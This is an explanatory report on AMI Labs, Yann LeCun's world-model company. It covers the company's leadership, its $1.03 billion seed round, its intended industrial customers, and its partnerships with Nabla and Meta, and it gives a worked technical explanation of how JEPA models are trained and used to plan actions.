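# AMI Labs' plan to sell world models to industry and robotics

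## What is AMI Labs, and what is a world model?

Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, is a Paris company that builds world models. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action someone might take. The French computer scientist Yann LeCun co-founded the company after leaving Meta at the end of 2025. Paul and Rooprai (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun’s AMI raises $1.03 billion*, that AMI meant to sell first to organisations that run complex systems, such as manufacturers and drug companies.

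Much of the company's appeal rests on LeCun's record. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images. Phone cameras, medical scans and driver-assistance systems still rely on it (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

### Who runs it, and from where

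LeCun is executive chairman. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, a former colleague at Meta who founded Nabla, a French health-technology company. LeBrun remains Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist, according to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025). LeCun is keeping his professorship at New York University and still lives mainly in New York. According to The Decoder, he has called himself "too disorganized for this, and also too old" to run a company day to day.

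AMI Labs lists five other founders on its website: Saining Xie, Pascale Fung, Michael Rabbat, Min Lin and Laurent Solly. Rabbat, a former Meta research director, is vice-president of world models and Xie has the senior science post, according to Noqta's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI Labs With $1.03 Billion Seed Round*. The company opened with about a dozen employees across Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore, as The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* reported in March 2026.

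AMI Labs is based in Paris partly for political reasons. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that industry and governments want a credible developer of advanced AI that is neither American nor Chinese, and that Europe has plenty of talent but doesn't always give it a place to flourish. He also wanted distance from Silicon Valley, which he described as "completely hypnotized" by generative AI.

### Why LeCun left Meta

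LeCun joined Meta in 2013 to found its research laboratory, FAIR. He directed it for about five years and then spent seven as the company's chief AI scientist. During those years Meta shifted its priorities towards large language models (LLMs), which are trained mainly to predict text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In June 2025 Meta put its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Meta cut about 600 AI jobs that October. Former employees had already described FAIR as "dying a slow death", according to Fortune (2025).

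LeCun has given several reasons for leaving Meta, not all of them about LLMs. He told MIT Technology Review that Meta was good at research but poor at turning it into products, and that closing FAIR's robotics group was a strategic mistake. He also said, in the remarks that The Decoder reported, that staying had become "politically difficult". LeCun says he had no technical influence on Llama, Meta's best-known language model, according to the notes for Unsupervised Learning's podcast episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). But SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) credits him with overseeing its development.

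LeCun also gave another reason when he announced the startup, writing that many of its applications would lie outside Meta's commercial interests (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Meta's business is with consumers and the advertisers who want to reach them. The natural buyers for a model that predicts how a jet engine or a steelworks will behave are industrial companies, and selling to them would have been a new line of work for Meta.

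The parting was friendly enough for the two companies to plan a partnership, although Meta did not intend to invest. LeCun has said Meta could become AMI's first client, and in March 2026 he was discussing using AMI's technology in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses.

### The March 2026 funding round

AMI raised its $1.03 billion in a seed round, the first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. Five investors led it together: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which is Jeff Bezos's investment office. Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup* also names Toyota, Samsung, Nvidia and the Dassault family's holding company among the backers, some of which may want the technology as well as a financial return. LeCun says that he took no money from Silicon Valley's venture capital firms. (Nvidia has its headquarters there, but it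 is a chipmaker.)

The investors valued AMI at $3.5 billion before adding their $1.03 billion. Paul and Rooprai call the $3.5 billion a pre-money figure, and Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) also states that it excludes the new cash, though some reports, including SiliconANGLE's, give it as the company's value after the round. Adding the cash gives a value of about $4.53 billion. If all the money bought newly issued shares, the new investors own about 23% of the company (1.03/4.53). If some of it had bought existing shares from the founders, the investors' stake would be somewhat larger, because less cash would have gone into the company.

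In December 2025 AMI was seeking €500 million (about $586 million at the time) at roughly the same valuation. It eventually raised about three-quarters more than that. The increase is strong evidence of demand for the shares but rather weak evidence about the technology. According to Smith, the company had no revenue when the talks began, and investors were valuing a research programme and the people who would carry it out.

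### What a world model does

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and a Google executive, defines a world model as a model that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. People make the same kind of prediction when they see a full mug of coffee near the edge of a table. They know without trying it that a push toward the edge will put the mug on the floor and a push away from it will not. The mug's position is the current state, the push is the action, and the mug on the floor is the predicted next state.

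Such a model makes planning possible. Someone who wants the mug to be safe can imagine both pushes and carry out the one with the better result. A machine can do the same by trying out sequences of actions in the model before it moves anything. Engineers call this kind of model action-conditioned because the proposed action is one of its inputs. Other world models take no action as input. Astronomers, for example, can predict where a planet will be next year without being able to move it.

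People acquire this knowledge early and mostly by watching. In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) described an experiment in which infants see a toy car that is pushed off a platform and appears to float. Six-month-olds barely pay attention, but ten-month-olds are astonished because they have since learned about gravity. He also said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas self-driving car companies have millions of hours of recorded driving and still cannot train a machine by imitation alone to drive as reliably as a human. LeCun attributes this difference to the good world model that the teenager already has and the machine lacks. He therefore wants to train machines on video and sensor readings, with most of the training done before they attempt any particular task.

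### Pictures or representations

Developers use the term "world model" for rather different products. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of the American company World Labs, called it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI" in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). LeCun says in the same article that it is turning into a buzzword. For AMI's plan, the important division is between models that output something a person can look at and models that do not.

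Generative world models output images, video or 3D scenes. Google's Project Genie, for example, creates photorealistic environments from a short prompt and predicts how they will respond to a user's actions, according to Fortune (2026). World Labs, the best-known startup building such models, announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to join the chipmaker AMD. World Labs (2026) expects the deal to close by the end of the year.

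AMI belongs to the other family, and its models are meant to predict representations. A representation is a list of numbers that a network uses to summarize an image, a video or a sensor reading. A good one keeps what matters for prediction and drops the rest. LeCun's favourite comparison is with the physics of gases. A litre of air contains so many molecules that nobody can measure where each one is going, but physicists can predict the pressure well with a short formula that ignores individual molecules and uses only the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas.

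LeCun argues that predicting every pixel of a video is like trying to track the molecules. In the Zurich talk, he imagined a camera panning slowly across the lecture hall and stopping halfway. A model asked to continue the video could reasonably predict more seats, some walls and perhaps a window, but it has no information about the faces of the people further along. Text is easier to predict because the next word comes from a finite vocabulary, so a model can give each candidate a probability. No one knows how to do the same for every possible frame of video. When LeCun's group trained a network about ten years ago to predict two frames from the preceding four, the results were blurry because the network had averaged all the futures it could not tell apart.

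Video generators now produce sharp, convincing clips, which is an obvious objection to LeCun's argument. He replies that a generator needs only one plausible continuation, which is far easier than representing all of them. He adds that such systems usually make their predictions in a representation anyway and turn them into pixels afterwards. That second point makes his distinction a little less clear. If both kinds of model predict in a condensed form, they differ in what that form must preserve. A generator must keep enough detail to draw a believable picture, while AMI's models need only keep what helps them predict the result of an action. The gas analogy cannot settle whether the extra detail does any harm, so that has to be tested by experiment.

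### JEPA in plain words

LeCun's design for the second family is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA ("embedding" is another word for representation). It has two main networks. The encoder turns raw data, such as a few seconds of video, into a representation. The predictor takes that representation, together with an action if there is one, and predicts the representation that comes next. During training, the encoder also processes what really happened next, and the training procedure adjusts both networks to bring the prediction closer to the representation of the real outcome. The system never has to redraw the scene, so the encoder can leave out details nobody could have predicted, like the faces in the lecture hall. But the encoder could also leave out everything by producing the same numbers for every video, which would make prediction trivially easy but useless. Researchers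 call this failure collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty in training a JEPA.

### LeCun's case against large language models

LeCun told MIT Technology Review that LLMs are extremely helpful to people who write, do research or program. But he objects to the belief that more data and computing power will bring them to human-level intelligence, which he says is "simply false". In a lecture at Brown, he said "AI sucks" and added that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

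His main complaint is that an LLM has no world model, so it cannot predict the consequences of its actions or compare those consequences to make a plan. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) after another, using the same amount of computation for each. He also argues that developers fill gaps in an LLM's abilities by paying experts to write good answers, which gets ridiculously expensive because there is always another question that nobody covered.

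LeCun says the first complaint applies only to "pure" LLMs. He accepts that newer systems do a primitive form of search when they generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. If the answer is a computer program or a mathematical proof, the system can run it or check it, and this covers a good deal of valuable work. The remaining dispute is whether search through sequences of words can ever work for a robot arm or a chemical plant, where a mistake may break something. LeCun believes the search has to take place among representations of the physical world.

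LeCun supports this with a calculation about data. A typical LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 100 trillion bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for around 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about a byte per second, which also comes to roughly 100 trillion bytes. Critics can fairly object that most of what a child sees repeats what the child saw a moment before. LeCun considers the repetition an advantage because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find. The calculation does show how much experience is never written down. It is a weaker argument against LLMs also trained on images and video, and it doesn't show that JEPA is the right way to use that footage.

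LeCun acknowledges that many people in AI disagree with him and think the field already has the right approach and only needs to scale it up. Investors are committing trillions of dollars to LLM developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". In May 2026, LeCun predicted that the industry would recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027.

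## What did AMI say it would sell, and has it sold anything?

AMI said it would license world models to companies that run complicated physical systems. As of early December 2026, it has announced no product, price or paying customer. Its only announced commercial agreement is with Nabla, the health-technology company that AMI's chief executive co-founded, and neither company has said that Nabla is paying AMI.

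### The customers AMI named

When the company announced its funding in March 2026, LeCun told Reuters that its near-term customers were manufacturers, carmakers, aerospace companies, biomedical firms and drug companies. WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* has a similar list and describes these as industries with lots of data. LeCun told WIRED that an aircraft engine manufacturer, for example, could use a realistic model of an engine to improve efficiency or reliability.

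Beyond that first group, he wants AMI to become "the main provider of intelligent systems, regardless of what the application is", Paul and Rooprai reported. He expects consumer products to come later and suggested a domestic robot, which would need some common sense about the physical world. Homes are harder for robots than factories because objects turn up in unexpected places. A factory can put a robot behind a fence and deliver every part to it in the same position.

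LeCun told WIRED that AMI would first work with partners such as Toyota and Samsung and then learn how to apply its technology more broadly. AMI eventually wants to build a "universal world model", a goal LeCun called "very ambitious". The model would be the basis for a generally intelligent system that could help companies in any industry.

Building a universal model is also a different technical problem from modelling one engine. A model of one engine has a fixed set of sensors and a short list of possible actions, such as changing the fuel flow. A universal model would have to predict the behaviour of machines that were not in its training data, with other sensors and controls. AMI could succeed only at modelling individual machines. It would then build custom models one machine at a time, which can be a decent business but needs many engineers for each new customer.

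AMI Labs gives a slightly wider list of markets on its website: industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. It describes them as applications where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". A pitch deck dated December 2025, which French Tech Journal has put online as AMI's, has four headings: smart manufacturing, enterprise automation, AI wearables and general-purpose robotics (AMI Labs, 2025). Enterprise automation differs from the other three because the deck describes it as piloting complex workflows in a business environment. That sounds like office work, and LLM developers already sell agents for it.

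*Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) says that AMI does not aim to compete with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be true of its first few customers, but a company that wants to supply intelligent systems for every application will eventually compete with LLM developers.

### Why AMI named customers but planned no early revenue

AMI did not expect to earn much from these customers when it named them. Sacra's analyst profile *AMI Labs* says the company is not optimising for near-term revenue and treats commercial sales as a goal several years away. In March 2026 AMI was still doing fundamental research and planned to keep training its models on video before testing particular applications with industrial partners.

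The two positions are compatible if the early customers mainly supply data and a place to run tests. A model can learn from internet video that unsupported objects fall, but to learn what happens inside a particular chemical reactor when an operator opens a valve slightly further, it needs sensor records that only the plant's owner has. Sacra counts this among AMI's main risks, since all its target markets depend on private data that AMI doesn't control.

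Sacra also describes how AMI would work with an industrial customer. AMI would take in a machine's sensor streams and train or adapt its world model to that machine's behavior. The customer could then simulate the results of several possible actions and choose a safe one. The work can't start until the customer gives AMI access to its records.

AMI needs access to the equipment as well. A model can predict recorded data well and still give bad advice, because the records mostly cover the settings that operators already use. If operators have always kept a furnace between 1,400 and 1,500 degrees, the data don't show what happens at 1,600. Someone eventually has to try the model's recommendations on a real furnace, and only the owner can allow that.

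Partners may also pay for some of the research. LeCun told WIRED that one advantage of leaving Meta was being able to "share the cost of development with other companies". AMI might therefore have income from joint projects long before it has a product. That income would show that a company found the research promising, but it would be much weaker evidence of commercial value than a customer renewing a licence because the model saves it money.

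Sacra warns that whoever owns the data AMI needs may keep most of the profit. A carmaker that hands over ten years of production records can ask for a low price in return, or insist that AMI never use what it learns from them to help a rival. That restriction would probably hurt AMI more than a low price, because a universal world model needs data from many companies.

The seed round gives AMI time to work this out. Its funding announcement, *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), which appears on the website of its investor Cathay Capital, says the money will support long-term research, global hiring and the development of reliable systems. AMI has not published a budget, but $1.03 billion over five years comes to about $206 million a year. According to Sacra, the company's two main expenses are computing and staff, and it wanted 30 to 50 employees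 within six months of its launch. If it had 50 employees who each cost $1 million a year, which is a generous guess, it would still have about $156 million a year for computing and everything else. AMI can afford to wait for revenue as long as it doesn't try to match the computing budgets of the big LLM developers.

### The timetable

AMI's leaders have given several dates for different achievements. In AFP's *French AI startup AMI announces $1 bn raised in funding*, LeCun said AMI would spend its first year on research and might begin talking to corporate partners within six to 12 months. Within three to five years, he hoped to produce "fairly universal intelligent systems" for almost any task that needs an intelligent machine, including driving and robotics.

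LeBrun's estimate sounds shorter. Becher quotes him as expecting to need about a year for "the first things we can use in the product". The quotation doesn't identify the product, but LeBrun also chairs Nabla, so he may have meant Nabla's software. Wikipedia's *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says not to expect a saleable product from AMI for around five years. Both estimates could be right if AMI's early work goes into another company's product and its own product takes much longer.

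| Milestone | What AMI's leaders said about timing | Date this implies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First models released | "Quickly" | None given | WIRED |
| Smart glasses with Meta | Among the shorter-term possibilities | None given | Paul and Rooprai |
| First technology usable in a product | About one year | Around early 2027 | Becher |
| Talks with corporate partners | Within six to 12 months | September 2026 to March 2027 | AFP |
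| End of the initial research year | One year | About March 2027 | AFP |
| "Fairly universal" systems | Three to five years | March 2029 to March 2031 | AFP |
| Domestic robots | Over time | None given | Paul and Rooprai |

AMI announced its funding about nine months ago. On this timetable it should still be doing research and perhaps negotiating with its first industrial partners, so its lack of customers is very weak evidence about whether the technology works. If it still had no industrial project in spring 2027, it would start to look behind schedule.

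### What form the product would take

The pitch deck says AMI will have two "revenue engines": technology transfer with partner companies, and product licensing, which would start with businesses and later include consumers. TechCrunch's *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup* (January 2026) also says AMI plans to license its technology to industry partners.

In a technology-transfer deal, a supplier usually works with a partner's engineers to build its technology into the partner's product or plant, then hands over the software and know-how. An engine maker, for example, might end up with a model that its own staff can run and modify. Licensing is more standardised because many customers pay to use the same model. The deck mentions APIs (application programming interfaces) as one way to license a model. A customer's software would send data to AMI's servers through the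 API and receive predictions, usually for a fee that depends on use.

Sacra describes a more specific pair of products: a paid API that AMI would host, and a downloadable version that customers could adapt and run on their own computers. It doesn't name a source. The deck's summary of the business model supports the claim about the API but doesn't mention a download, and AMI's website mentions neither. No public first-hand statement from AMI confirms both products, so the downloadable version is plausible but unconfirmed.

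It is plausible because many of AMI's intended customers would have trouble with a hosted service. Sacra points to regulated industries, where a company may have to keep its data in a certain place or run its software on computers with no outside connection. A hosted model could also be too slow. A robot that corrects its movements ten times a second has a tenth of a second for each decision, and it could lose much of that time sending video to a distant data centre and waiting for the answer. Connections also fail, and a manufacturer might accept that risk for a model that plans next week's maintenance, but probably not for one that steers a heavy robot arm.

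### How AMI could charge for open technology

AMI also says on its website that it wants to work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source". LeCun told WIRED that he favors openness because AI is too powerful for any one private company to control. Becher says AMI plans to publish research and open-source tools while developing products that companies can license.

AMI says it will publish its findings and release substantial portions of its code, according to the trade publication VKTR. Published code lets other people repeat a model's training if they have the data and enough computers. Open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download and run, let them skip the training. AMI's stated plan leaves it free to keep the weights of its most valuable models private.

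Even with open weights, AMI would have things to sell. Sacra compares the plan to "open core", a common software business model in which a company gives away a basic version so that many people learn to use it, and charges for the extras that large organisations need. Sacra says AMI could charge for deployment, adaptation to a particular field, safety layers and support.

A carmaker that wants to reduce defects on its paint line, for example, could download a free base model that has learned a lot about how objects and liquids move. But that model would not have learned how this line's paint reacts to humidity, or which settings the operators are allowed to change. AMI could charge for connecting the sensors, training the predictor on the factory's records, limiting the actions the model may recommend, and providing support when something goes wrong. Companies often pay for this kind of help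 with free software because an hour of stopped production can cost more than the support contract.

The carmaker could hire someone else to adapt the free model, or start from a different one. Meta has released V-JEPA 2, a JEPA trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and Sacra warns that such releases could turn part of what AMI wants to sell into a free commodity. AMI would then have to rely on adapting models better than others do, or on what it had learned from earlier customers' data.

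AMI's long-term goal is a universal world model, but the more general its base model becomes, the less adaptation each customer needs and the less AMI can charge for it. If the universal model worked on almost any machine straight after download, AMI would have little to sell except hosting and support, which would give it a strong commercial reason to keep the model closed. VKTR expects that the promise of openness "will be tested". Mistral, also based in Paris, made its name with open-weight language models but later put stronger ones under commercial licences.

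Open weights would also limit AMI's control over who uses its models. LeCun told WIRED that he and other AI executives have no legitimacy to decide for society which uses are good or bad, and that in liberal democracies the democratic process should decide. He pointed out that Ukraine uses autonomous drones to defend itself against Russia, years after some AI leaders tried to ban such weapons. AMI's website promises systems that are "controllable and safe". For a model that anyone can download, this can only mean that the system does what its operator wants within the limits the operator sets, which gives no protection against an operator with bad intentions.

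### The Nabla agreement

Nabla announced its partnership with AMI on 18 December 2025, almost three months before AMI's funding round. Nabla makes an assistant that listens to medical consultations and drafts clinical notes. At the time, more than 150 health systems and provider groups used it. Nabla (2025) called the agreement an "exclusive strategic partnership" that would give it first access to AMI's emerging world-model technologies. LeBrun, who was still Nabla's chief executive, described this as "privileged access".

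The same announcement covered LeBrun's move to AMI. Delphine Groll, another co-founder, would keep running daily operations while the board looked for a permanent chief executive. Nabla presented this as a planned transition that the board supported. TechCrunch and Becher describe an exchange in which Nabla backed LeBrun's move and received preferential access to the technology.

Nabla wants AMI's models because it hopes to move from software that writes notes to agents, which carry out steps in a clinical workflow on a doctor's behalf. It aims to be the first company to bring "FDA-certifiable" agents to healthcare (the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices in the US). It expects world models to handle continuous signals such as vital signs, audio and medical images, and to let clinicians ask what would happen if they chose a different action. The product would still use LLMs alongside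 the world models.

Nabla's *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (2026), published on the day of the funding announcement, gives a second reason. The American health system has more than 40 core medical specialties and over 130 subspecialties, each with its own way of working. Nabla argues that LLMs are difficult to adapt to such specialised fields because the models need huge datasets. It hopes a world model could learn each field more efficiently.

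Nabla also says that world models will make decisions "deterministic" and "auditable". A deterministic system gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. This makes it easier to test, but it can still make the same mistake every time. Auditing may be difficult because a JEPA makes its predictions as lists of numbers that a doctor can't read, so someone would have to build tools to translate them into statements about the patient. Nabla cites clinical research on its existing assistant but has not presented results from a medical world model.

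AMI's clearest gain from the agreement is LeBrun, who has founded and run companies and who worked under LeCun at Meta after it bought his earlier startup, Wit.ai. Nabla could also give AMI a way into hospitals. Sacra regards the agreement as a template for later ones, in which a partner would get early or exclusive access in return for data, a real setting for tests and a route to buyers. But Nabla's announcements do not say that AMI will receive patient data, which privacy laws would restrict in any case.

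The two companies have not disclosed any fee, how long the agreement lasts or what "exclusive" covers. If it covered all of healthcare, AMI could not offer the same technology to other medical companies, yet three months later LeCun named biomedical and pharmaceutical firms as near-term customers. The exclusivity is therefore probably narrower, perhaps limited to assistants for clinicians.

As evidence that industry wants AMI's technology, the agreement is weak because the two companies are so closely connected. LeCun was a founding investor in Nabla and advised it for years. LeBrun has a senior post at both. Cathay Innovation and HV Capital had invested in Nabla before they helped to lead AMI's seed round. A contract with a manufacturer that owned no shares in AMI and had no old friends there would be much more convincing. (Toyota and Samsung are both shareholders, so a deal with either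 would only partly meet that standard.)

### The talks with Meta

Meta is the other possible early customer with a personal connection to LeCun. He told WIRED that he went to see Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 and said he could develop world models "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta". Zuckerberg replied that the two companies could work together. In March 2026 LeCun told Reuters that Meta's smart glasses were "probably one of the shorter term potential applications".

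It makes sense that glasses might come before robots. AMI's pitch deck describes a wearable assistant that watches streaming video, remembers what it has seen and understands the context. It could tell its wearer where the car keys are without moving anything, so it might not need an action-conditioned model. The assistant's mistakes would usually be annoying, whereas a robot's can break equipment or injure someone.

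A sale to Meta is far from certain. Meta still does its own JEPA research and could build such an assistant without AMI. Sacra describes Meta as both AMI's intellectual ancestor and a direct competitive threat. Neither company has announced an agreement on the glasses since the March interviews.

### What has appeared since March 2026

LeCun told WIRED that AMI would release its first models quickly, although he didn't expect most people to notice. Public developments since then have mostly been in research. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported on a group of preprints, papers posted before formal review, that came out of LeCun's circle in late May. According to Tech Times, they supported the target JEPA aims for but showed that current models are still brittle. A brittle model may work well in familiar conditions but fail after a small change, a serious weakness in a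 factory where tools wear down and suppliers change materials.

These papers may not count as AMI's output, because LeCun still supervises doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at New York University, and their work may belong to the university. Even a paper by AMI's own staff would not be a product, because a buyer also needs software that runs reliably on its equipment and someone to maintain it.

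In June 2026, AMI's website still listed no product, price or customer. When LeCun spoke at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, Dina described the company as building world models. AMI has not announced a contract with Toyota, Samsung or Meta. World Labs, by comparison, launched its 3D-scene generator, Marble, before AMI put up its website in January.

AMI may have pilot projects that it hasn't made public, since industrial companies often keep trials of new technology confidential, especially when the trials involve production data. A paying customer is less likely to stay secret for long. AMI will probably need to raise more money before its universal model is ready, and few things would help it more with investors than a well-known manufacturer saying publicly that it pays for the technology.

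## How does a JEPA system choose an action?

A JEPA system generates many possible sequences of actions, estimates where each would lead, and carries out the start of the one it predicts will end nearest the goal. In the slides for his Brown lecture, LeCun presented this as how AMI's agents work. He contrasted it with systems that go straight from a situation to an action, as he says LLM agents do. Many robots also go straight to an action, using vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction directly to movements.

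The easiest published example to follow is LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that LeCun helped develop. It is a research system for simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues report in *LeWorldModel* (2026) that the model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours.

### From a picture to a prediction

At time t a camera delivers an observation, oₜ. The encoder turns it into a representation, zₜ:

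zₜ = enc(oₜ)

In LeWorldModel, the observation is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers, and the representation is a list of 192 numbers.

The predictor, g, takes the representation and an action, aₜ, and outputs the representation it expects next:

ẑₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ, aₜ)

The hat on ẑ marks a prediction, not the encoder's output for a real picture. The action might be the direction and speed of a push. LeWorldModel bundles five consecutive motor commands into one action, so each prediction covers a useful stretch of time. On most tasks its predictor also receives a few earlier representations, because a single picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

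Training uses recordings of pictures and the actions that came between them. The encoder processes the real next picture to get zₜ₊₁, and the loss measures how far the prediction was from it:

prediction loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

The double bars with the small 2 mean that the two lists are subtracted entry by entry, and the differences are squared and added up. If the prediction were (0.5, 2.0) and the real outcome (0.4, 2.3), the loss would be 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Training gradually adjusts the networks to reduce the loss across the whole dataset. Nobody has to label the recordings or say which actions were good. The actions can even be clumsy, as long as together they cover what can happen.

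Planning requires predictions several steps ahead, so the predictor has to take its own output as input, and small errors can grow. RoboJEPA, a much larger model from Meta, prepares for this during training. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, added a second loss for which the model receives only the first few real representations and all the actions, and must predict the rest from its own predictions. (They also add up absolute differences instead of squares, which makes large errors count for less.)

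### Collapse, and how to prevent it

In a collapsed model, the encoder and the predictor both output the same list, c, for every picture, so the loss is ‖c − c‖² = 0. But the model would be useless for planning, because every plan would appear to end exactly at the goal.

Meta's I-JEPA and V-JEPA close the loophole with a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first. Training compares each prediction with the copy's output but doesn't adjust the copy directly to reduce the loss. This works well in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that the method doesn't in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

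A simpler remedy is to freeze an encoder already trained on other data and train only the predictor, so the encoder can't drift towards giving the same output for every input. Zholus and colleagues did this with Meta's V-JEPA 2.1. But the predictor then depends on the information the encoder preserves, which may not include the detail that matters in a particular factory.

Developers can also train both networks together and add penalties for representations that vary too little. PLDM, an earlier model from LeCun's circle, does this with a seven-term loss. Developers have to choose six weights to balance the terms, and values that work well for one task may work poorly for another.

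LeWorldModel needs only two terms:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Z stands for all the representations in a training batch, and λ (lambda) is a weight, normally 0.1. SIGReg, short for Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer, penalises representations whose distribution differs from a Gaussian, which is a bell curve extended to many dimensions. Checking this directly is hard because each representation has 192 numbers, so SIGReg picks 1,024 random directions, projects the representations onto each, and tests whether the resulting numbers form a bell curve. A theorem guarantees that if every projection matches, the full distribution does too. A collapsed encoder fails the test badly because its projections all land on a single point.

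SIGReg makes representations vary but doesn't control what they vary with. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The researchers, at the German manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, trained LeWorldModel on a simulated task in which a small disc pushes one of several small objects to a coloured zone. It succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials, although the same design solves the T-shaped block task 98% of the time.

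The encoder had dropped both the disc and the objects from its representation. Random actions changed only 0.37% of the picture per prediction step, so ignoring everything that moved barely raised the prediction loss. To fix this, Strohm and colleagues added a small network trained to predict the action from two consecutive representations, which forced the encoder to keep the effects of actions. Success rose to about 35%. Much of that came from trials where the disc only had to move itself, and the success rate on the hard pushing trials was 16%. The same problem could occur with a factory camera that films a whole workstation while a small tool moves in one corner.

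### Searching for a plan

A JEPA system also needs a goal, which in most of this research is a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns it into a representation, G. The system then takes the current representation, z₀, and a candidate sequence of n actions, and applies the predictor n times:

ẑ₁ = g(z₀, a₀), ẑ₂ = g(ẑ₁, a₁), and so on up to ẑₙ

The cost of the sequence is the squared distance between its predicted end and the goal:

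cost = ‖ẑₙ − G‖²

Planning means finding the actions with the lowest cost. The networks themselves don't change during the search.

In a toy example, the representation is a single number that starts at 0, and the goal is to reach 1.8 in two steps. The predictor adds 0.9 times the action to the current state. Someone proposes four plans and also asks what would happen if the state after step one could not exceed 0.8.

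| Plan (first action, second action) | Predicted state after step one | Predicted final state | Distance from goal | Within the 0.8 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0 | No |
| (0.8, 1) | 0.72 | 1.62 | 0.18 | Yes |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.45 | Yes |
| (−1, 1) | −0.90 | 0 | 1.80 | Yes |

With no limit, (1, 1) wins because it should land exactly on the goal. With the limit, the system rejects that plan and chooses (0.8, 1), which should fall 0.18 short. (The table gives plain distances. Squaring them would not change the order.)

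Real systems have too many possible plans to list, so LeWorldModel searches them with the cross-entropy method. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) credits the method to the mathematician Reuven Rubinstein. The search starts with 300 random sequences of five actions each, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The predictor estimates where each sequence would end, and the method keeps the 30 with the lowest cost. It uses the average and spread of those 30 to draw 300 new sequences, then repeats the process. After up to 30 rounds, the average becomes the plan.

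In the toy example without a limit, the two best plans are (1, 1) and (0.8, 1), so the next round would search around (0.9, 1). Both plans have the same second action, so a search based on only those two would never try another value for it. That is one reason to keep 30 plans instead of two.

The full search tests up to 9,000 sequences, and Maes and colleagues report that it takes less than a second. It may still miss the best plan, since the best early candidates can all lie in the same mediocre region. The search also gets harder as a machine gains more controls. A robot arm with seven joints has seven numbers to choose at every step, while a large plant may have hundreds.

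Goal pictures are awkward to use outside the laboratory. An engine maker can't photograph "4% less fuel", and would have to score predicted outcomes some other way, for example by a predicted fuel reading. Goals could also be given in words. Strohm and colleagues trained a small network to turn a sentence into a goal representation. On simple navigation, this succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 100% for goal pictures. It did much worse when the sentence described a push.

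### Why the system has to plan again

The table assumes the predictor is accurate. Suppose each action actually moves the state by 0.8 times its size instead of 0.9, perhaps because a surface has more friction than in the training data. The plan (0.8, 1) would then end at 0.64 + 0.8 = 1.44 instead of the predicted 1.62, leaving the system 0.36 from its goal rather than 0.18.

Planning again after the first step recovers most of this. The camera shows that the state is 0.64, not the predicted 0.72, so 1.16 remains. If larger actions are available, the system chooses an action of 1.16/0.9, or about 1.29. This actually moves the state by 0.8 × 1.29 = 1.03, to 1.67. A third step would bring it to about 1.79. The model hasn't improved, but each new plan starts from a real observation, so every such step removes eight-ninths of the remaining distance.

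Control engineers call this cycle of planning, acting and observing model predictive control, and the process industries have used versions of it since the 1970s. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a planner that predicted thirty steps ahead succeeded in 36% of episodes when it never observed the real outcome, and in 52% when it executed one step at a time and observed each result. Feedback helped much less when the planner predicted only a few steps ahead, because none of its predicted plans came close to a distant goal.

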